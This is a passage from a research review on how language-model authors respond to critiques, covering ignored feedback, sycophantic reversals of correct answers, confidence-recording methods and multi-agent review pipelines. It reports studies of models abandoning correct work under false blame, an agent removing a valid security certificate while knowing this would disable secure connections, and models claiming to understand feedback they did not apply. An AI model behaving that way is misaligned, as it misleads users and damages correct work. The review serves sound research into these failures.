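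A model that misunderstands a correct critique or fails to apply it can appear to have rejected it. For example, one geometry problem asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Scout answered 1/4, assuming that the region near the centre is a rectangle with sides half as long. GPT-4.1 mini correctly objected that the boundaries are the perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the centre to the corners, which are generally oblique. When asked, Scout said that it had updated its understanding and accurately restated the point about oblique lines. It then drew the bisectors, described the region as a square, and answered 1/4 again.

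The right answer is 1/2. If the rectangle is cut into quarters, each quarter has the centre at one corner and a vertex at the opposite corner, and the perpendicular bisector between those two points cuts the quarter in half. GPT-4.1 mini identified the false assumption but did not supply this step. Scout took up some of the criticism and changed its argument, but its answer stayed at 1/4, so comparing only the answers would miss the change. Scout did not reject the criticism, but it is unclear whether it failed to understand what an oblique boundary implies or could not calculate the area.

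Jiang and colleagues asked author models directly whether they understood the feedback. The models said they did more than 95% of the time, and said they would update their beliefs more than 96% of the time. These answers make open refusal unlikely as a general explanation, but they do little to rule out misunderstanding, because a model can claim to understand a criticism it has misread.

The base-16 task is the clearest case of an author model being unable to carry out a repair. One problem is 69837 × 17635, with both numbers in base 16. The feedback included a correct worked multiplication with only the final sum masked. The model could see, for instance, that 69837 × 5 is 20F913, and had to add the partial products in base 16. No author model solved more than a fifth of these problems after ten rounds.

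Both versions of Claude nearly always succeeded on ordinary multiplication, where the filter also hid the partial products. Because they had less help there, unwillingness to accept it is a poor explanation for their failure in base 16. They were probably much worse at base-16 arithmetic. GPT-4.1 mini was also worse at it, and some of its added comments were wrong. Jiang and colleagues lowered the ceiling to allow for these errors, but the models revising their answers still fell short of it.

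Similarly, if an author does not know a trivia fact and the filter removes it from the feedback, even a good hint may not be enough. The instructions for o4-mini included a category for problems that exceed the author's knowledge, but the published results merge the six categories into three, so they give no separate count of failures caused by lack of ability.

A fourth cause may be that models copy their earlier mistakes from the prompt, largely regardless of what the feedback says. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. Every model became more likely to repeat a failed call once that call and its error message were in the transcript. The models' most likely output reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error, which suggests that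 the models were copying from the transcript. The prompts in *Feedback Friction* also contained every earlier wrong answer, so copying might explain some of the repetition there, though the two studies used very different models and tasks.

### Two accounts of confidence

If high confidence makes models reject feedback, it should predict less improvement after feedback. The September 2025 version of *Feedback Friction* gives conflicting accounts of whether it does. According to the abstract, the study ruled out overconfidence as a cause. An appendix supports that claim with a measure based on the probability that the model assigned to each token of its first answer. The measure predicted whether the first answer was right, but not how much the model improved with feedback.

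The main text of the same version uses a different measure, semantic entropy, and finds that it does predict improvement. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers, grouped them by final answer, and calculated

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of group *i*. If all 50 answers agree, *H* is 0, and if they divide evenly between two answers it is about 0.69. Authors with entropy near zero fixed almost none of their initially wrong answers, while those with higher entropy fixed 40% to 80%. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, drops the statement about overconfidence and reports instead that high-confidence predictions resist correction.

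The two measures can disagree because a model may vary its wording but reach the same answer every time, which lowers the first kind of confidence and leaves the second high. The published account is better supported, but it is a weak causal explanation. Jiang and colleagues describe sampling the answers after the author had received the feedback. An author that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after feedback is already resisting it, so the measure partly describes the behaviour it predicts. A working pipeline also couldn't treat low entropy as a sign of resistance, since an author that has settled on the right answer would produce it too.

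### Ignored hints in a small model

Small models can ignore a correct hint even on much easier problems. In *Dual-Track CoT*, Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve school word problems together. One copy, the author, proposes one step at a time. The other, the critic, scores each step from 0 to 3 and adds a short hint. If the score is low, the author tries the step again. After a fixed number of retries, the pipeline accepts the step whatever its score.

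In one problem about post-it notes, the author had to work out how many notes someone had bought. The correct calculation was used + remaining − start, but the author calculated start + used − remaining. The critic correctly objected that the equation did not account for 23 notes, but the author reused the same structure over several retries, until the critic scored it more leniently and accepted it. In a few milder cases, the critic named a specific flaw, but the author only rephrased the step.

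Patil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in these cases was repair rather than detection. However, the post-it hint mentioned missing notes, not the faulty equation, so the author may have misunderstood it. The author's training probably also contributed, because its examples contained only correct steps and never a wrong step followed by a hint and a correction.

Ignored hints were a smaller weakness of the system than the critic's own errors. Patil and colleagues read all 50 solutions and give no count of ignored hints, but they list more cases in which the critic approved a wrong step or rejected a sound one. The loop sometimes worked, as when the author responded to a hint about the distances in a travel problem by replacing 60 − 45 = 15 miles with the correct 40 − 15 = 25. The author and critic together solved 36 of the 50 problems, the trained author alone solved 34, and the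 original model with an ordinary prompt solved 39.

### Newer models and fixed feedback

Comparing several authors under the same kind of feedback tests the author's importance more directly. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 recent models on seven benchmarks. It measures how often a model solves a task within five tries when it receives feedback after each failure, with five independent tries without feedback as the control. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst authors on three of the benchmarks.

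| Benchmark | Authors | Tasks | Gap without feedback | Gap with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF (following complex instructions) | 7 | 30 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| MBPP Pro (programming) | 4 | 45 | 18.5 | 31.1 |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 4 | 40 | 10.8 | 51.7 |

On HumanEval Pro, author models that looked similar without feedback differed greatly once they received details of the tests they had failed. With the same kind of feedback, replacing the worst author with the best would raise the success rate by about 52 points. On AdvancedIF, feedback that listed the requirements an answer had missed nearly erased the differences between authors. A missing requirement is often easy to add once identified, whereas a failed test shows that a program is wrong but leaves the author to work out why. The samples are small, but they suggest that the choice of author matters more when the feedback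 leaves more of the problem for the author to solve.

Yen and colleagues also found that some revisions did not address the feedback, and that some models resubmitted the same answer unchanged. Other revisions addressed every point but broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met, which is a failed repair rather than a failure to use the feedback. Giving the author a summary of its earlier attempts could lower the success rate, so removing text that an author might copy can also make revisions less successful.

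*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the one in *Feedback Friction*. A teacher model that could see the solution or the results of hidden tests guided a student through several attempts at hard problems in mathematics, programming, visual puzzles and general reasoning. GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models all left many problems unsolved. A check for leaks found that the teacher might have revealed the solution in only 0.3% of cases.

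On the mathematics problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro began at almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 improved more with feedback. This could mean that the ability to use feedback is partly separate from the ability to solve problems unaided. GPT-5 may also have received better critiques if each model taught itself, which is possible because the leak check mentions both Gemini and GPT models as teachers.

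Other results are more favourable to the model doing the revision. *RefineBench* (2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems from 11 fields and marked the answers against checklists. Most models gained little from five rounds of refining their own work, but most improved substantially when told what was missing. Without seeing the checklist, they had difficulty with the critic's job of identifying which items needed work.

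Some of these gains may be accidental corrections. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students with a specific misconception and received feedback that addressed that misconception, addressed a different one, or was generic. Stronger models switched to the correct answer in all three conditions, apparently by solving the problem again. They may have been able to solve it from the start, since they were only playing students who could not.

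*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes the necessary control by having a larger and a smaller model improve flawed responses both with and without a user's comments. On the more natural examples, the larger model resolved 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller model resolved 26% and 53%. The smaller model gained more percentage points, but it had far more failures left to fix. Assuming feedback never prevented a fix that a model would have made without it, it led to fixes for 63% of the larger model's remaining failures and 36% of the smaller one's. Even with the comments, the smaller model left nearly half of the problems unresolved.

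## Correct answers abandoned after criticism

Some author models ignore correct critiques, while others yield too easily to criticism and replace correct answers with wrong ones. The second error is a false reversal. An unnecessary edit that leaves a correct draft correct does not count as one. Most of the evidence concerns false reversals that follow a false alarm, not unprompted ones.

### Who is responsible for an accepted false alarm?

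When the critic wrongly objects to a correct answer and the author accepts the objection, both have erred, and fixing either role would prevent the loss. In pipeline A, the invented example used earlier, these false reversals spoil 5.4 of the 60 correct drafts. A perfect critic or a perfect author would save all 5.4, so replacing both would save no more.

Blame therefore depends on which role someone can replace. The Shapley value would assign 2.7 answers to each role whatever the false-alarm and acceptance rates were, so the even split doesn't show that the roles perform equally badly. It is more useful to compare the roles with the shared loss excluded. A perfect author would then add 13.0 points to pipeline A, and a perfect critic would add 7.4.

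Simply making the critic object less often also makes it miss more errors, and simply making the author accept fewer critiques also makes it reject more correct ones. To avoid this tradeoff, at least one of them must be able to tell a correct draft from a wrong one.

### Where self-correction loses answers

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traced why models abandoned correct answers to college-level materials science problems. Five models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, each answered 1,025 text-only problems. Each model was then told to find problems with its answers and improve them, using the same prompts given to GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment.

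Self-correction made 342 correct answers wrong and fixed 233 wrong ones, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. The reported accuracies imply that about 67% of the drafts were correct, so self-correction spoiled about 10% of the correct drafts and fixed about 14% of the wrong ones. To break even at that starting accuracy, the models needed to fix wrong drafts at about twice the rate at which they spoiled correct ones.

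| Main cause of the loss | Share of the 342 spoiled answers |
|---|---|
| False report of a problem | 69.6% |
| Over-correction of rounding or precision | 8.7% |
| New calculation error | 6.9% |
| Confused knowledge | 6.0% |
| Invented constraint | 5.4% |
| Error in extracting the final answer | 3.3% |

False problem reports account for about 238 of the lost answers. Had the models kept those answers, self-correction would have gained 2.5 points overall. Either a critic that raised no false reports or an author that rejected them would have achieved this. But the revision prompt was worded as if the reported problems were real, which gave the author little encouragement to reject them. The 238 cases also exclude any false reports that the author resisted, so the false-alarm rate and the acceptance rate can't be calculated from them.

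The same models often failed to change wrong answers. In 56.1% of the cases where an answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated its original answer. The net loss was largest on easy questions (2.6 points) and smallest on hard ones (1.1 points), as the break-even condition would suggest.

### Challenges that contain no evidence

Earlier experiments found that models abandon correct answers even when someone merely questions them. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models classification tasks and followed each answer with one of five challenges, a setup they called the FlipFlop experiment. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

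The size of the drop in accuracy depended on how the challenge was worded. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" reduced accuracy by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" reduced it by 22.9. Only the second includes a claim that the answer is wrong, and neither includes a reason.

Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones. It still lost accuracy because about 88% of its first answers were correct. At those rates, for every 100 questions, it would make about 9 correct answers wrong and could fix at most 3.5 wrong ones. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

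*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics and medical questions, using rebuttals that escalated from a plain contradiction to a claim of expertise, then a justification, then an invented citation. Changes from right to wrong, which the paper calls "regressive" sycophancy, made up 14.66% of all responses, and changes from wrong to right, or "progressive" sycophancy, made up 43.52%. Rebuttals with invented citations caused more regressive changes than any other kind.

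The 14.66% understates how often the models gave up correct answers, because it is a share of all responses, including those that started wrong. At least 43.52% of responses started wrong, so at most 56.48% started right, and the models abandoned at least 26% of those. The overall sycophancy score is also misleading because it adds the two kinds of change together. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this treats a warranted correction and an unwarranted reversal as the same fault. The regressive rate is still used by itself, for example as the main SycEval measure in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026).

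### Recording the evidence before the criticism arrives

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested a way to prevent false reversals without training. Before the author sees any criticism, it writes a private list of the main claims its work depends on. For each claim, it gives its confidence from 0 to 1 and the evidence, such as a test that passed. It then receives the criticism together with the list and a rule for using it:

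- If confidence in the disputed claim is at least 0.5 and the criticism is vague, keep the work and ask which case failed.
- If confidence is at least 0.5 and the criticism is specific, check the reported fault and revise only if the check confirms it.
- If confidence is below 0.5 and the criticism is specific, fix that claim and leave the rest alone.
- If confidence is below 0.5 and the criticism is vague, ask a question before editing.

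In one coding session, an agent wrote a class to handle cookies during login, and the code passed all 153 hidden tests. A simulated user then complained that the cookie handling "doesn't seem right. Redo it." The agent without a record apologised, rewrote the code and broke three tests. The agent with a record had listed the disputed behaviour at 0.95 confidence, with a passing test as evidence. It kept the code, explained how it worked and asked which case needed changing.

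Bui tested five Gemini models in several settings. The table shows results from two settings for the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the strongest, Gemini 4.0 Argon. In patch review, each model judged whether a code patch met each requirement, then judged again after a complaint that named no fault. On Humanity's Last Exam, each model received mistaken criticism of its correct answers.

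| | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Patch review, false reversals without a record | 28.41% (25 of 88) | 8.89% (37 of 416) |
| Patch review, false reversals with a record | 0% (0 of 88) | 0% (0 of 433) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, false reversals without a record | 70.2% (33 of 47) | 7.5% (6 of 80) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, false reversals with a record | 14.9% (7 of 47) | 6.2% (5 of 80) |
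| Humanity's Last Exam, final accuracy without a record | 27.6% | 68.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, final accuracy with a record | 44.1% | 63.8% |

The patch-review result is dramatic but easy to overinterpret. The patch never changed, so a "reversal" meant a changed verdict, not broken code. The complaints contained no specific objection, and under the rule, a confident model should hold firm against exactly that kind of complaint. A model that ignored all criticism would also have scored zero.

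On Humanity's Last Exam, the record helped the weakest model a great deal. The strongest model abandoned only six correct answers without the record, so it had little to gain, and it abandoned five with it. Its final accuracy fell by 4.3 points with the record, presumably because it also kept more wrong answers.

In live coding, accepting a mistaken complaint did not always break the code. Untreated Argon made unnecessary edits after mistaken complaints in 22 of 38 cases but broke a working requirement in 3. With a record, it made unnecessary edits in 8 of 35 cases and broke nothing. The rate of accepting mistaken criticism and the rate of harm can be very different, as Cuadron and Gupta also found when they rejected correct code at random.

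### A measure that counts both mistakes

An author could avoid every false reversal by refusing all criticism. Bui therefore uses balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to keeping correct work under mistaken criticism and repairing faulty work after valid criticism:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − *p*FR) + *p*SC) / 2

Here *p*FR is the false-reversal rate under mistaken criticism, and *p*SC is the share of faulty work that the author repairs after valid criticism. An author that never changes anything scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and so does one that always accepts the criticism, breaking all correct work and repairing all faulty work.

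In a test on professional reports and calculations, each of five models received 15 correct drafts with mistaken criticism and 5 flawed drafts with valid criticism. Across the models, this made 75 cases of mistaken criticism and 25 of valid criticism.

| Method | Correct drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 0.71 |
| Record written after the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 0.75 |
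| Record written before, without confidence values | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 0.75 |
| Full record written before the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 0.90 |

Models without a record abandoned 41 of 75 correct drafts (*p*FR = 0.547) and corrected 24 of 25 incorrect ones (*p*SC = 0.96), so their balanced accuracy was (0.453 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.71. With the full record, models kept 32 more correct drafts and missed one more correction, which raised balanced accuracy to 0.90.

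Equal weighting suits a comparison of authors, but a real critic may be right much more or less than half the time. If a fraction *q* of the criticism is mistaken, the share of challenged work that ends up correct is *q*(1 − *p*FR) + (1 − *q*)*p*SC. At the rates in this test, the full record does better than no record whenever more than about 9% of the criticism is mistaken. That threshold is rough because the estimate of the record's downside rests on a single draft. Still, the best choice of author depends on the critic, and protecting against false alarms makes less sense as they become rarer.

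### Why a later record recovers little

Writing the record after the criticism reduced false reversals by less than a quarter as much as writing it beforehand. Both cases used the same prompt for writing the record and the same rule for using it, so the difference was whether the author had already seen the criticism. Bui attributes this to the author rationalising the critic's view and writing a weaker record that agrees with it.

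Bayes' rule makes the problem clearer. An author's odds that its draft is right should change as follows:

odds after criticism = odds before × P(criticism | draft right) / P(criticism | draft wrong)

Suppose an author is 90% sure its draft is correct, which is odds of 9 to 1. A critic that objects to 20% of correct drafts and 80% of wrong ones then objects to this one. The objection should cut the odds by a factor of four, to 2.25 to 1, leaving the author 69% sure. But if the objection first makes the author doubt its earlier checks and restate its original confidence as 60%, applying the same factor leaves it only 27% sure, and it abandons the draft because it has counted the objection twice. Recording the author's confidence before the critique prevents this by keeping the starting figure at 90%.

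The formula also explains why some objections deserve almost no weight. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strict reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study, rejected correct and wrong code at nearly the same rate, so its rejection should barely change an author's confidence. In Bui's patch-review test, however, a bare complaint lowered the models' confidence about equally whether or not the patch met the requirement.

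Records written in advance but without confidence values saved few drafts. That version also used a different revision rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the confidence values. On Humanity's Last Exam, all five models made fewer false reversals with records that had confidence values but no written evidence than with full records. Bui notes that the evidence was often filler such as "checked manually".

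Part of the benefit may therefore come from the author model keeping a number because it has already written it down. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a similar effect when they asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible, although seeing the answer gave it no new evidence that the answer was right.

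### Stubbornness and its price

Bui tested whether prompts telling the author to stand firm would work as well, as they might if commitment explains some of the gain. The test used 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half with hints that wrongly challenged a correct answer and half with hints that identified a real mistake. With prompts that called for more stubbornness, the models rejected more of the mistaken hints but also more of the valid ones. Such a prompt makes the author less likely to change its answer but doesn't help it judge which hints are right.

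The table shows balanced accuracy as a percentage. The stand-firm rule told the model to keep its answer unless the criticism contained new evidence.

| Model | No instruction | Stand-firm rule | Most stubborn prompt | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 56.9 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| 3.5 Flash | 69.1 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| 3.6 Flash | 70.4 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| 3.8 Flash | 71.6 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 79.0 |

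The untreated models gave way to criticism too easily, so the correct answers they kept by becoming more stubborn outnumbered the valid corrections they rejected. The record improved results further, but by at most 2.4 points over the better of the two simpler instructions. In a separate run of the report test, the stand-firm rule provided most of the protection without a record. The four Flash models spoiled 35 of 60 correct drafts without help, 4 with the rule and none with the full record.

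Keeping a record of separate claims had a clearer advantage over the stand-firm rule in unfinished work, where a general rule cannot distinguish finished parts from unfinished ones. When a simulated user sent bug reports in the middle of a coding task, 3.5 Flash left its code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid reports under the rule, but responded to all 11 with the record.

Even an honest record can lead a model to keep a wrong answer if the checks behind it are weak. In a financial test without access to documents, the smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and more than 70% of the replies contained a helpful hint. The record reduced Flash-Lite's pass rate from 66% to 20% and 3.8 Flash's from 74% to 42%. Argon's first calculations were better, and its pass rate fell only from 86% to 84%. On a set of 1,000 SycEval questions, the record reduced false reversals for every model but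 lowered balanced accuracy for four of the five.

### From simulated users to reviewer agents

Bui's critic was a simulated user whose mistaken complaints were usually brief and included no failing case. A reviewer agent is more likely to name a fault and argue for it. An author model can respond to "Redo it" by asking for details, but it has to check a specific false claim such as "4 × 12 is 46". The near-perfect patch-review scores therefore do not show how well the method would work against a detailed but mistaken critique.

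Models can defer too much to other models as well as to human users. In the latitude experiment, the prompt attributed the advice to a fictitious language model and stated that model's accuracy. The models being tested gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule would justify. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports a case with a real reviewer agent. The reviewer read only a paper's abstract and wrongly claimed that the paper undermined the novelty of a research idea. The agent refining the idea accepted the objection without checking it and changed direction. After several rounds of this, its ideas became safe and uninteresting.

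The style of a critique also affects how often a model accepts it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) challenged eight models' answers to multiple-choice questions with wrong answers from other models. On average, the models abandoned 45.2% of their correct answers when a formal prompt gave the other model's full reasoning, and 16.4% when a formal prompt gave its answer without reasoning. They abandoned 75.7% after the bare assertion "The answer should be C". The formal prompts also included an instruction to consider the model's own earlier analysis, which may explain some of the difference.

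These results suggest that the problem carries over to reviewer agents, though probably at different rates. The remedy is less certain to carry over. Bui describes a session in which an agent had met all six goals and resisted a vague complaint. When it next updated its record, it listed that complaint as evidence that the work needed revision. After another complaint, it rewrote the code and no longer met five of the six goals. In a pipeline with several rounds of review, old false alarms would have many chances to enter the record this way, and in multi-agent debate they could come from several critics at once.

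### The author as a second critic

An author that weighs a critique must decide whether the draft or the objection is right. This repeats the critic's task, with the critique as extra evidence. Zhang and colleagues observe that checking a materials science solution often takes nearly the same knowledge as solving the problem. If so, an author that lacks the knowledge to check its draft also lacks what it needs to recognise a mistaken objection.

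The measures reflect this overlap. Reviewers were scored earlier with Youden's *J*. The equivalent score for an author is *p*SC − *p*FR, and balanced accuracy is (1 + *p*SC − *p*FR)/2. The author's score also depends on how well the author repairs errors.

Kim and Khashabi compare the two roles more directly in their main experiment. They showed each model the same pair of conflicting answers in two settings. In the first, the model had given one answer and a user challenged it with the other. In the second, the model chose between the two answers as a neutral judge. When the model's own answer was wrong, the alternative was always correct, so the model never had to work out a correction itself.

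| Model | Correct answers abandoned, challenged / judging | Wrong answers corrected, challenged / judging | Difference, challenged / judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% / 13.4% | 49.0% / 39.7% | 25.5 / 26.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% / 35.7% | 46.6% / 54.5% | 19.8 / 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% / 43.4% | 91.6% / 69.7% | 11.3 / 26.3 |

GPT-4.1 gave up far more correct answers when challenged than when judging, but it also corrected more wrong ones. Its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, measured by the difference in the last column, hardly changed. GPT-4o mini, unusually, gave way more often as a judge, but its ability to tell them apart was also about the same in both roles. For six of the eight models, the two differences were within 4 points of each other. This pattern would result if the models used the same judgement in both roles and the challenge mainly changed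 how readily they gave way.

Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout were exceptions. They distinguished right from wrong answers much better as judges than when challenged in conversation, by 15 and 13 points respectively, so the conversation itself contributed to their errors. Kim and Khashabi suggest presenting the dispute as an evaluation task in a new session. In a pipeline, a fresh copy of the author model would compare the draft with the critique before any revision.

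The replacement test is hard to interpret because the author and the critic both need to check drafts. Even the perfect author defined earlier can ignore every false alarm only if it can check its own drafts. When an evaluator replaces the author with a stronger model, some of the gain may therefore come from better checking rather than better writing or repair. To separate these effects, the evaluator could have the old and new models judge the same disputes without revising anything. If the new model judges better, it might help just as much in the critic's role.

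In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents for faults in work that was demonstrably correct. The agents could find evidence supporting their work but could not access the facts that would settle the dispute, so they should have left the work alone and asked for more information. Across 14 recent models, the agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs.

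Stronger models often abandoned a correct answer after finding the evidence that supported it. In one task, a team leader blamed a valid security certificate for a fault. The agent found that there was no replacement and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections to the website, but it removed the certificate anyway. Better checking would not have prevented this, because the agent already knew what would happen.

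## How multi-agent systems pass critiques to authors

The agents in those experiments always received the criticism. In a multi-agent system, a correct critique can also go unused even when the critic and the author are both competent, because the system's rules determine who sees it and whether anyone must act on it.

Suppose the critic in the baker's problem writes "4 × 12 is 48, not 46". The system might pass the author only a score. The comment might arrive after the last permitted revision, so that the system submits 17 without giving the author another turn. Or the author might correct its answer to 19, only for the other agents to vote for 17. An observer who compares the answers would record no uptake in any of these cases, and the earlier formula would blame the author. Uptake therefore needs a finer split:

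uptake = delivery × response × adoption

Delivery is the share of correct critiques that reach the author while it can still revise. Response is the share of delivered critiques that lead the author to write a different version, and adoption is the share of those versions that the system carries forward. Response measures the author's behavior, while delivery and adoption measure the hand-off, meaning the rules and message formats that connect the critic and the author.

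### A review pipeline against an open discussion

*Precise but Uncoupled*, by Yang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on the hand-off from critic to author. It compares two ways of organising the same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

In one pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor acts as the author and writes the solution, and a reviewer either approves the solution or writes a diagnosis and an instruction for fixing it. The executor receives the reviewer's comments in a separate "advice" field of its prompt. The pipeline allows two rounds of this feedback before it submits an answer.

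In the other system, three peers hold a discussion, and a poll of their confidence determines which one speaks each turn. Each peer can approve a candidate answer, reject it or propose a replacement. The group can submit an answer only if all three approve it.

Both systems could submit up to three answers per problem. Another copy of gpt-oss-120b compared each submission with the answer key and returned a hint if the answer was wrong. The final accuracy therefore benefits from using the answer key to decide when to stop, so the accuracy of the first submission better reflects ordinary use.

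| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First submission correct | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct within three submissions | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Objections that concerned a wrong answer (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that drew an objection | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Correct objections after which the next answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Changed answers that were right | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| False alarms after which the answer was still right | 92.1% | 70.8% |

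The pipeline's reviewer was better at telling wrong answers from correct ones than the discussion's critic. The published counts imply that it objected to about 22% of correct answers, compared with 51% in the discussion. Youden's *J*, the share of wrong answers objected to minus the share of correct answers objected to, was about 0.53 for the pipeline and 0.36 for the discussion. Precision alone would not establish this difference, because it also depends on how many drafts are wrong, and the pipeline's drafts were wrong more often. However, two-thirds of the pipeline reviewer's correct objections left the next answer unchanged.

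Higher uptake explains only part of the difference in repairs. Correct objections led to a right answer 5.1% of the time in the pipeline and 28.6% of the time in the discussion, or 5.6 times as often. Uptake was 2.8 times as high in the discussion, and changed answers were twice as likely to be right. The same model wrote the answers in both systems, so its general ability cannot explain either difference.

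The pipeline was better at resisting mistaken critiques, but this didn't make up for the repairs it missed. Based on the counts, the pipeline corrected about 25 answers and spoiled about 6 per 1,000 reviews, while the discussion corrected about 129 and spoiled about 73. The discussion's rules made critiques hard to ignore, whether they were correct or mistaken.

Neither system helped much on the two easiest of the benchmark's ten levels. On levels 6 to 9, they solved 10 to 20 percentage points more of the problems than a single agent that also had three submissions. But the discussion used about 616,000 tokens per problem, enough for 33 direct attempts. Yang and colleagues did not compare it with a vote among that many attempts, the kind of baseline that beat debate in Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

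### What the uptake figures count

The study counts a critique as taken up when the answer the system carries forward changes, so the submission rule partly determines the result. In the discussion, an objection often comes with a new answer, which the system can adopt at once without an author having to accept the objection and make the repair.

In one published example, a multi-agent system corrected its answer by choosing the better of two drafts, without any author using a critique to repair its own. The problem was to find the possible final values when someone repeatedly pairs up the numbers from 1 to 1,024 and replaces each pair with its difference. The group's candidate answer was the even numbers up to 1,024. A peer proposed stopping at 1,022, the system swapped in that answer, and the group approved it. The peer had already given this correct answer in the opening poll.

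The example of a lost critique is also ambiguous. The problem was to find the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence bounded, and the pipeline's author answered 1. In the second review, the reviewer correctly objected that some larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹). The pipeline submitted 1 anyway. It allowed only two rounds, so the author apparently had no turn left to respond. The reviewer's answer was also wrong. The correct value, 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, is larger by about 2⁻⁴⁰⁴¹, so adopting the reviewer's answer would not have made the submission correct. The study still counts the objection as useful because the draft was wrong.

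The answer key may also have improved the reviewer's scores. If the reviewer's instructions contained a notice that a submission had failed, the reviewer was not allowed to approve a solution, so some of its objections were compulsory. On problems the system had already failed once, such objections would usually be right, which would raise precision without showing better judgement.

The discussion probably gained most of its lead over the pipeline before its reviews began. Its first submissions were already ahead by 5.8 points, whereas review raised the share of correct answers by 6.7 points per attempt in the discussion and 5.8 in the pipeline, a difference of only 0.9. The comparison is rough because the review figures include later attempts at failed problems. Some of the early lead may come from criticism that peers exchanged while talking, since the study counts reviews only from the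 approval phase, but it could equally come from having three agents propose answers.

In a smaller test with another model, higher uptake didn't guarantee higher accuracy. When Google's Gemma 3 27B was used for the agents on 835 of the problems, correct objections changed the answer 9.2% of the time in the pipeline and 74.2% of the time in the discussion. Yet the pipeline solved 65.6% of the problems and the discussion only 58.7%. The discussion also did worse than a single agent with three submissions (60.5%), and its first submissions (38.3%) were less accurate than one direct answer (42.6%).

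### Changing only how the critique reaches the author

The pipeline and the discussion differ in their prompts, memory, number of turns and approval rules, so comparing them cannot show the effect of the hand-off alone. Yang and colleagues therefore reran all 4,181 problems with gpt-oss-120b on two modified versions of the pipeline. One required the author to begin its reply by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. The other placed the critique beside the current solution in the author's main working context, instead of in the advice field. A separate stress test kept the critique in the advice field and allowed more rounds of review.

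| Version of the pipeline | First submission correct | Correct within three | Wrong drafts left unchanged | Uptake of correct objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.8% | 85.2% | 48.8% | 33.6% |
| Required acknowledgement | 71.0% | 82.5% | 79.2% | 20.0% |
| Critique in working context | 74.5% | 86.3% | 69.8% | 24.7% |
| More review rounds | 74.8% | 86.3% | not given | not given |

(A chart in the same paper puts uptake for the two altered hand-offs at 17.5% and 22.7%, which doesn't change their order.)

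Requiring the author to acknowledge the critique made the pipeline worse. The author could satisfy the instruction by writing the acknowledgement and then repeating its old answer. The result comes from only one wording, and a prompt that asked the author to say which step it had changed might work better. Still, like the models' assurances in *Feedback Friction*, the result suggests that an author's agreement with a critique is not good evidence that it used the critique.

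Moving the critique into the working context raised final accuracy by 1.1 points. But uptake, the share of correct objections that changed the answer, was lower than in the original pipeline, and the author left more of its wrong drafts unchanged. On both measures, the new version beat only the version that required an acknowledgement. Higher uptake therefore can't explain the gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the new format helped the author solve some problems earlier, so the reviews they counted dealt with harder cases. That is possible, but it would make measured uptake a poor guide to how well the format works.

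The gain is also small, about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent samples, although comparing them problem by problem could be more precise. Extra review rounds reached the same final accuracy without changing the format, but the share of false alarms that spoiled an answer rose from about 8% to 18%.

### Debates in which every agent sees every answer

Multi-agent debate shows every agent all the others' reasoning. This should help if critiques failed mainly because they never reached the author, but the results have been mixed.

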